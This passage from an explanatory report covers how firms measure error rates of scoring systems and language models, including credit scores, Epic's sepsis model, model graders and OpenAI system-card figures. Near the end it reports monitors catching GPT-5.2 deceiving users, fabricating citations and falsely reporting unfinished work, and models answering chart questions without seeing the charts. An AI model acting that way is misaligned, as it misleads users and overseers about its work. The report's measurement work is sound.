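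The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

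Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the gap came from having too few minority borrowers in the training data. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, then gave the groups equal weight or trained a separate model for each. Neither change affected the gap much. Differences in what the files contained, including past defaults, the variety of loans and the number of accounts, explained 46–53% of it. In a simulated mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups roughly halved the differences in approval rates.

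Blattner and Nelson's figures depend on proxies. They inferred race from names and addresses, used estimated incomes, and substituted other debts for mortgages. But a second method, based on banks lending more freely just before certain regulatory examinations, gave similar gaps of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Most lenders can't follow refused applicants as Blattner and Nelson did. They learn whether the people they accepted repaid, but not whether the others would have. Employers likewise never see how rejected candidates would have performed, and hospitals may have no diagnosis for patients they didn't test. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%)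 ended in default. The bank had refused the applicants it considered most likely to default, so this rate is a poor estimate for the other 5,780.

The problem is worse when past decisions depended on something the model can't see. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of loan officers who refuse applicants with a court judgment against them, even if their scores are good. If the training data don't include court judgments, the model learns from good-scoring applicants who have no judgment against them and underestimates the risk of those who do. Retraining may not correct the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. Each round of training then pushes the model towards the highest confidence its settings allow, because the data contain no refused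 cases that could show it was wrong.

Tests on accepted applicants also mislead. Kozodoi and colleagues note that they overstate a model's performance, because an earlier model judged these applicants the least risky. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows how little such a test may reveal. Suppose a lender accepts a quarter of all applicants, and half of those accepted default. One model predicts that everyone will repay, and another that everyone will default. Each is right about half of the accepted applicants. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. More records of accepted applicants can't settle which model is better.

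A lender can still assume a limit on how much refused applicants differ from accepted ones, as Mansouri does with the odds of default. If 10% of accepted applicants with a certain profile defaulted, and the odds for refused applicants with the same profile are between half and twice as high, then between 5% and 18% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The factor of two is a judgement that the lender has to defend with outside evidence.

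### The Epic sepsis model

Records can also be wrong. Random mistakes weaken the link between a score and the outcome, so safe borrowers look riskier than they are and risky ones look safer. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the system learns them. A well-known example is a model from Epic Systems, a US hospital software vendor, that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

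In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on close to 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76–0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis.

The labels explain much of the difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by recognising cases that doctors were already treating, which is of no use as a warning. The Michigan team used a clinical definition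 of sepsis and excluded scores produced after doctors had intervened.

Distribution shift may have contributed, since the test data came from different hospitals and later years than the training data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

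Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better than the first at all four, with an AUC of 0.82–0.92 compared with 0.65–0.84. But the sites still needed very different alert thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, with a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

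### Language models that rank patients

Hospitals are also testing general-purpose language models for triage, the decision about which patients to see first. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, the evidence has to come from tests. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven models assigned urgency levels to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The two best models agreed with the physicians' level in 61.7% of cases. The study used the physicians' judgement as the standard, so some disagreements may have been the physicians' mistakes.

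Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 children's visits and asked which child was the more urgent case. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, and did better when the two children differed more in urgency. Newer models are now available and may score higher.

A high score can depend on the choice of test cases. Six models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate care, which the models generally recognised. They more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home, so accuracy should be lower in a clinic that sees mostly mild cases.

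Firms can test a language model for unequal treatment without waiting for outcomes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses mortgage applications with typically Black or White names and compares a model's approval rates for the two groups within each credit-score band. This can show whether names affect the decision, but not whether approved applicants would repay.

### What the usual remedies can repair

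Collecting more data works best when the new cases come from the same group and setting. Data from elsewhere introduce distribution shift, which can outweigh the benefit of a larger sample, as *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) found for health data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) started with models trained on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and added 1,000 patients from another to the training data. Averaged across hospitals, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2% and the worst lowered it by 4.1%. At one hospital, adding data from any other source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but reduced it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other".

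Tan and colleagues found that choosing the source with the most patients from a subgroup, the highest share of them, or the most similar ones didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose when the added data brought the rate of predicted outcomes closer to the subgroup's actual rate. This rule is hard to follow because a hospital needs outcomes from the subgroup to measure that rate. Tan and colleagues favour combining careful selection with recalibration, which adjusts the scores after training. But for the "Other" group, recalibration increased the worst-case loss from 3.4% to 13%.

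Reweighting gives a small group more influence on a model without adding any information about that group. If the lender counts each of its 200 self-employed borrowers 99 times, the standard error of their default rate is still 2.1 percentage points. Reweighting can help if the model had failed to fit a pattern in the data, but it can't add history to a thin credit file or represent applicants unlike anyone the lender has accepted.

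Lenders often try to fill that gap by guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, a technique called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues tested it on an unusual set of loans that a lender had approved at random, and found only modest gains. Using a better evaluation method to decide how many applicants to accept helped more, raising profit by about 8%. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while the share of defaults the model catches collapses.

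Approving some applicants at random shows whether they repay, but it leads to some additional defaults. A firm can reduce these losses by choosing which outcomes to collect. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes, selecting those that mattered most to the worst prediction errors. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about those errors, compared with 16% when the outcomes were selected at random.

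A lender's system can also decline to score applicants it has too little data on, but those applicants still need a decision, and the lender learns nothing new about them unless it lends to some. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that applicants from historically excluded groups tend to have sparser records, so a rule that sets uncertain cases aside may affect them most and could itself be unlawful discrimination. The rule also needs a sound measure of uncertainty. Many developers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but Young proves that the models can agree completely about a kind of case that none of them has data on.

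### A data-gap check before use

Before using a scoring system, a firm should count its cases by subgroup, site and period, and report the error rate with an interval for each. The EU's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for high-risk systems, but the check is worth doing even where the Act doesn't apply. The firm should count outcomes as well as people, because a group of 1,000 borrowers with four defaults gives only four chances to see whether the system catches one. If 10% of borrowers default, dividing 20,000 borrowers by five subgroups, four branches and four quarters leaves an average of 250 borrowers and about 25 defaults in each cell.

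*Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculates error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 with the outcome and 30 without. These minimums are low, and estimates from groups near them are imprecise. One comparison uses 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in another, and an error rate of 50% among 31 cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Uncertainty intervals show which results are fragile. When the same models were rerun with only the numerical settings changed, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose intervals had included the pass mark changed, while none of the other 43 did.

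Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such a check in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of Epic's model at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores, and reported results by patient group, type of hospital and week, some of which are below.

| Patients | Encounters | Sepsis cases | AUC (95% interval) |
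|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| Emergency visit without admission | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 (0.91–0.94) |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 (0.74–0.76) |
| Small "critical access" hospitals | 11,215 | 102 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| Multiracial or other race | 2,268 | 36 | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |
| Admitted through obstetrics | 1,397 | 1 | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |

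The overall AUC of 0.89 overstates the model's performance. Most patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to tell apart from the very ill. Among patients admitted from that department, who accounted for three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75.

An interval can also mislead, as in the obstetric row, where it looks precise but depends on a single case of sepsis. Under another definition of sepsis, which also produced one obstetric case, the AUC was 0.04 with an interval of 0.03–0.05. The method for calculating intervals therefore has to suit small groups. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, switches methods for groups of 50 or fewer because the standard one performs very poorly there.

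Comparisons between periods can mislead when outcomes take years to appear. Last year's loans will show fewer defaults than older ones because the borrowers have had less time to default, a problem that *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) examines. Comparing loans at the same age helps, but borrowers with high and low credit scores may default at different speeds.

Some groups will be too small for any statistical test to be useful. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, chance alone would produce four refusals in a group of four one time in sixteen, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) gave simulated groups a 15-point disadvantage and detected it in about 9% of runs with five people and 95% with 120. It recommends treating groups without statistically significant results as unresolved, not as fair. A firm can collect more cases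 or pool similar groups. If it suspects harm in a group that is still too small, it has to look at other evidence, such as which details the system uses and how staff act on its scores.

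## How a firm can measure its system's error rate

Counting training cases shows where a system is likely to fail. To measure how often it fails, a firm has to check a sample of its outputs and divide the number of errors by a denominator. The choice of denominator can more than double the measured error rate.

### One system, several rates

Suppose a firm asks its chatbot 100 questions. The chatbot answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 20. The firm can truthfully report three different hallucination rates.

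| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20/100 | 20% |
| Questions the chatbot attempted | 20/80 | 25% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 20/40 | 50% |

The first rate is the chance that a customer who asks a question gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer the chatbot gives is false, which matters more to an employee deciding whether to rely on that answer. The third, which the AA-Omniscience test uses, is how often the chatbot guesses when it can't answer correctly. The third rate can reverse a ranking based on the first two. A second chatbot that gets 85 questions right and 15 wrong, and never abstains, does better on the first two, at 15% each, but worse on the third, at 100%.

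A firm also needs a rule for scoring responses that make no factual claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) scores each response by the share of its claims that evidence supports, and gives a zero to any response that makes no claims. On one set of questions, leaving those responses out raised one method's score from 10% to 78%.

Long answers contain many claims, so a low error rate per claim can become a high rate per response. If each of *k* claims has an independent probability *p* of being false, then

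share of responses with at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If errors are independent, a 1% error rate per claim means that 26% of responses with 30 claims contain at least one false claim. With 100 claims, 63% do. Errors often cluster, which lowers these figures. If every response were either entirely true or entirely false, only 1% of responses would contain an error.

The error rate per decision may also differ. If each decision depends on one of a response's 30 claims, and that claim is as likely to be false as the others, 1% of decisions rest on a false claim. If staff catch half of those, the decision error rate is 0.5%. The system then has error rates of 1% per claim, 26% per response and 0.5% per decision. The firm needs the rate per response to plan how much correcting its staff must do, and the rate per decision to estimate how many customers it will harm.

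### Choosing and grading the cases

A firm should draw the sample at random from its system's real cases, because invented questions may not resemble them. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers about political news with 3,135 prompts. About 48% came from online discussions and 24% from experts, who included prompts designed to expose failures. The rest were synthetic. This mix is good for finding weaknesses, but an error rate measured on it isn't the rate ordinary users experience.

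A firm should also group its cases by type and by what is at stake, and check extra cases from the rare but serious groups. To estimate its overall error rate, it then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all cases. For example, suppose 95% of a bank's enquiries are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% concern disputed payments, with an error rate of 10%. If the bank checks 500 responses from each group, it will find about 55 errors in 1,000 responses, or 5.5%. The rate across all its enquiries is only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

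The firm should define severity levels before anyone sees the results, since staff might otherwise downgrade embarrassing errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that read health records and place medical orders, and used fixed rules to assign each error one of four severity levels. The last column of the table below adds invented equivalents for a bank's chatbot.

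| Level | Potential effect on a patient | Equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None that is plausible | A misnamed form in an internal note |
| S1 | No harm, or a need for monitoring only | Wrong opening hours |
| S2 | Temporary harm that needs treatment | A wrong fee that the bank later refunds |
| S3 | Permanent harm, life-sustaining treatment or death | False advice that costs a customer their home |

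The rules assign a severity level to each error based on the circumstances. Failing to replace a patient's magnesium is an S3 error if the magnesium level is below 1.0 mg/dL. A dose ten times too high is also S3, while one ten times too low is S2. No clinician reviewed these severity levels, so a hospital would need to arrange a review before using them.

Written rules seem to make severity grades more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had language models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 without written rules and 0.66 with them. The models and details also differed between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference. But when an independent clinician applied the rules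 to 12 findings, nine grades matched exactly and the other three were one level apart.

The firm must also choose the source it will check claims against, such as its current fee schedule or the customer's file. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, scores fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long responses, and the ranking of methods changed. The paper scores a true claim that lacks supporting evidence the same as a false one. Wilde and colleagues instead tell graders to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Summaries of customer files need the stricter rule, under which an unsupported claim counts as an error.

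Documents written by professionals can be an unreliable reference for measuring a system's errors. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note.

Graders should not know which system produced an answer or how others judged it. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined 141 summaries where two language models and the original human label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases from one dataset and 87% from the other. The original labels may well have been wrong, but the adjudicators had read the models' explanations first, which could have swayed them.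 The adjudicators agreed with each other in only 83–88% of cases.

Experts also disagree with each other. In the tests by Wilde and colleagues, agreement between experts, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited and 0.69 on whether that source was a state-controlled news outlet. A firm can check its graders by hiding claims with known answers among the claims they grade, as researchers did with PhD-level specialists in *DeepFact* (2026).

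### How many cases a claim needs

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a firm checks *n* cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*, where the 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. After 300 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Pieces Technologies, a health care company, claimed a rate of severe hallucinations below one per 100,000. To support a claim like that, a firm needs to check about 300,000 cases and find no errors. If it finds one, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so it needs about 470,000 cases.

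These numbers hold only if graders catch every error. If they catch 80%, the limit for a sample with no detected errors becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and the firm needs 375,000 cases instead of 300,000. The cases also have to be independent. A firm that checks 6,000 answers to each of 50 questions has checked 300,000 answers but learned little about the other questions its customers ask.

Most samples will contain some errors, and the firm should then report a confidence interval with the error rate. Five errors in 100 cases give a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2–11%. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 3.7–6.5%. The firm needs a separate interval for each type of case and severity level it makes a claim about.

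### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Few firms can pay people to check hundreds of thousands of answers, so many use a language model as the grader. Its mistakes distort the measured rate, but the firm can correct for them if it knows two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The correction, which dates from 1978, is

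true error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 5% of answers. The true error rate is then (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 385 are wrong, and the grader catches 308 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,615 right answers, so 192 false alarms bring the number of flagged answers to 500.

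Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and provide an interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. They define the two terms the other way round, with sensitivity as the share of right answers that the grader accepts, so a firm needs to check which definition a published figure follows.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends mostly on specificity. In the example above, lowering specificity by one point changes the corrected rate about 25 times as much as lowering sensitivity by one point. Suppose the firm estimated the 98% specificity from 200 answers that people had labelled right, four of which the grader wrongly flagged. The 95% interval for specificity is then about 95% to 99.4%, so the true error rate could be from about zero to 5.5%, even if the firm knew the sensitivity exactly. The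 firm should therefore spend most of its labelling budget on answers that turn out to be right. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

### How reliable model graders are

Model graders can do well at judging answers to short factual questions. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's verdicts on 1,853 answers with human labels. The model missed 0.46% of the wrong answers, but it also marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. At those rates, a system that is wrong 2% of the time would appear to be wrong about 10% of the time.

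Agreement is lower when graders have to compare claims with sources. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model grader judged whether the cited sources fully supported each of 80 claims, and they agreed on 69%. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports higher agreement. Three model graders agreed with one human annotator on 80–90% of claims in one sample, and with another annotator on 90–95% in a separate sample.

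A grader's accuracy also depends on the task. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting hallucinations, reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. GPT-5.4-mini scored 86 out of 100 on text generated from structured data, but 60 on question answering and 57 on summaries. A much smaller model trained for the job scored 91, 71 and 72 on the same tasks, so a firm with enough labelled examples may do better by training its own grader.

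Omissions are especially hard to detect. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a fact in medical notes, then measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the original. Across eight grader designs, this happened 79–94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50–63% of the time for omissions. Random guessing would give 50%. Graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version still caught only 37% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones.

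A grader also needs to see the evidence. When Ghafouri showed six model graders only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct cases and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. With the full record of the agent's actions and the health data it had received, the best graders flagged flawed cases 81 percentage points more often than correct ones. But in nine of 40 wrongly passed cases that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader's explanation included the fact that a reported value contradicted the health record.

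Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 1% of cases contain an error, only 25% of the warnings from Ghafouri's best grader would be correct, compared with 63% at an error rate of 5%. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 replies from mental health chatbots, 87 of which contained hallucinations. A grader that passed every reply would be 98% accurate without catching any of them, so high overall accuracy can hide poor detection. One established detection method caught none of the hallucinations.

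Adding more model graders helps only modestly, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Combining all six of Ghafouri's graders raised the 81-point difference to only about 85. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 84 cases, and the median verdict of three language models was the same in 73 of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a grader may miss the errors that its own family of models tends to make, though Ghafouri found no such pattern after accounting for the type of error. Adding a different kind of check helped more. A majority vote of the model graders caught 87% of the planted errors, and adding a program with fixed rules about doses, patient identity and required tests raised this to 97%.

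Some automatic detectors judge an answer by signals such as the model's uncertainty about its own words, rather than by the answer's meaning. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that developers often tested these detectors against a flawed standard, which counted an answer as false if it shared too few words with a reference answer. When a language model graded the answers instead, one detector's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Answer length alone worked about as well as some of the more elaborate methods. The tests used two small models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

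A firm that publishes an error rate measured with a model grader should publish how often the grader accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, measured against human labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both rates, with uncertainty intervals that treat verdicts on the same question as related.

### Why benchmark scores transfer poorly

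A vendor's benchmark score can't replace these measurements, because the benchmark's questions, users and grading rules differ from the firm's own. Benchmarks often test a model without the search tools and instructions that the firm adds, and a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training. Settings chosen on a benchmark can also fail on other data. For example, none of the alert thresholds that Fox and colleagues chose on their benchmark worked on notes from commercial products.

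Most benchmarks also ask each question once, whereas a firm's customers ask the same thing many times in different words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how repetition and variation affect accuracy. It used 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, each in four versions with different details, such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every version six times, without tools. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would get a task right 16 times in a row, with four tries at each version.

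The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter consistency measure. Small differences between models were also larger on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency. Part of the gap came from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise Opus 5.5's consistency score from 63% to 67%.

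If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86%, which means that errors are concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Repeating a question reveals the second kind of error, which a single try can easily miss.

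Rewording a question reveals other errors. When one of the 12 best models failed at a task, it usually failed on one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one task about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A firm that tests only one wording of "Can I cancel my policy?" could miss another wording that reliably produces a false answer.

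Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how models perform in ordinary use. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, an error that matters little to a firm that handles only text. People were right 91% of the time, but they answered only one version of each task, and only once, so their score can't be compared with the 86%. The method is more useful to a firm than the score. The firm can take a few hundred of its own common questions, write several versions of each, and run every version several times.

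### Monitoring after launch

Customers' questions, the firm's rules and the model itself can all change after launch, so the firm has to keep measuring its error rate. Only regular random samples give a dependable estimate of the overall rate, and they have to be fairly large to show a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the firm needs to check about 1,100 answers before the change and 1,100 after it. If it checked 200 a month, it would usually miss the rise unless it combined several months of results.

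Complaints and other user flags can reveal serious errors that a sample misses, and the firm should investigate those at once. But flags are a poor measure of the error rate, because people seldom report a falsehood that they believed. Suppose a sample shows that 2% of 100,000 monthly answers are wrong, while users correctly flag 60. Users are reporting only 3% of the errors, and a fall in complaints could just mean that fewer people report the errors they notice. An automatic grader that screens every answer finds more errors but still misses some kinds. The firm should have people check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, as well as those it flagged.

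Every change to the model calls for a new test, including changes the provider makes. During the work on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its users to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A firm should also test the system again if it lowers the model's reasoning effort to save money. When Kelly and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet 5.5 from its highest reasoning effort to a low one, its consistency score fell from 68% to 35%.

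The old and new versions should answer the same questions so the firm can see which answers changed. If an update corrects 30 answers out of 1,000 and makes 12 correct answers wrong, the error rate falls by 1.8 percentage points, but one of the 12 could be an S3 error that the old version did not make. The test set also needs new questions because correct answers change over time. Wilde and colleagues replace about 500 of their prompts each month to keep up with the news.

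An update can also invalidate the correction for the grader's errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A value of 0 means that the verdicts are no better than chance. In one of Fiedler's tests, applying one model's correction to both models produced a confident result in favour of the worse one. After a major update, people therefore need to label a fresh set of answers from the new version before the firm can trust its corrected error rate.

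## Measured error rates of general-purpose assistants

Because ChatGPT is popular, OpenAI can sample real use on a scale that few other firms can match. It has tested its models on prompts like those people send to ChatGPT, and it reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release.

### ChatGPT conversations in August 2025

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. Two of the models were new: gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length first. The other two were their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. A language model with web access then checked the factual claims in the responses and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI published these results:

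| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.8% figure excludes responses whose only errors were minor. If 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and it made 7.2 correct claims per response, it made about 0.34 wrong claims per response, or about one for every three responses. The share of responses with an error of any size is therefore between 4.8% and 34%, depending on how much the errors cluster. GPT-4o made about one wrong claim per response. Its successor gpt-5-main made fewer, but it also made fewer correct claims, so part of the drop in errors per response may come from less detailed answers.

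To check the grader, OpenAI asked people to judge the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which it took as a reason to trust the grader. That may be right, but the 25% disagreement rate is more than five times the 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's claims that the grader marked wrong. OpenAI doesn't report missed errors and false alarms separately, so outsiders can't correct the 4.8% for the grader's mistakes.

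The comparison between models is more reliable than any one rate, because the same grader judged all four models and the gap between 4.8% and 22.0% is large. Tests on public questions gave a similar result. When OpenAI asked gpt-5-thinking and o3 for biographies and for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing.

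### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test in December, again on prompts representative of real conversations. The company judged GPT-5.2 Thinking to be on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The shares of wrong claims were 0.8%, 1.5% and 1.1%, respectively.

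These figures aren't directly comparable with the August series. Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone would probably have moved both figures in the same direction. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. The difference between o3's 22.0% and GPT-5.2's 5.8% is therefore not a reliable measure of the rate of progress.

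The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, and by the December card's figures, GPT-5.2 had only about 21% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5. The announcement describes a test at maximum reasoning effort with a search tool on, and OpenAI cautioned that the models it used as graders may make errors.

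Browsing makes a large difference to error rates. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) repeats figures that the news site Mashable took from the December card, which are 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5, apparently with browsing off. If these are also shares of responses with a major error, browsing roughly halves GPT-5.2's rate. This matters to firms that build products on the model, because many requests made through OpenAI's developer interface don't use browsing tools, whereas ChatGPT browses by default.

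OpenAI also reports a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing enabled in each of five fields, including finance and tax, law and regulation, and current events. This appears to be a share of claims rather than responses, so more than 1% of responses could contain a hallucination.

The December card also gives a deception rate from real traffic, which is easy to confuse with a hallucination rate. OpenAI ran monitors over the reasoning that GPT-5.2 Thinking produced in pre-release trials with ChatGPT users and judged the model deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes fabricating facts or citations and giving answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, but also making false reports about tools or unfinished work. It wouldn't include a wrong answer that the model reached in good faith and stated plainly.

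In the same card, OpenAI removed the pictures from questions about charts and measured how often a model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the time when the prompt allowed a free answer and 88.8% when it required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time in both cases. A firm that makes an assistant fill in a form may create the same problem if the form has no box for "don't know".

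### Tests on conversations that users had flagged

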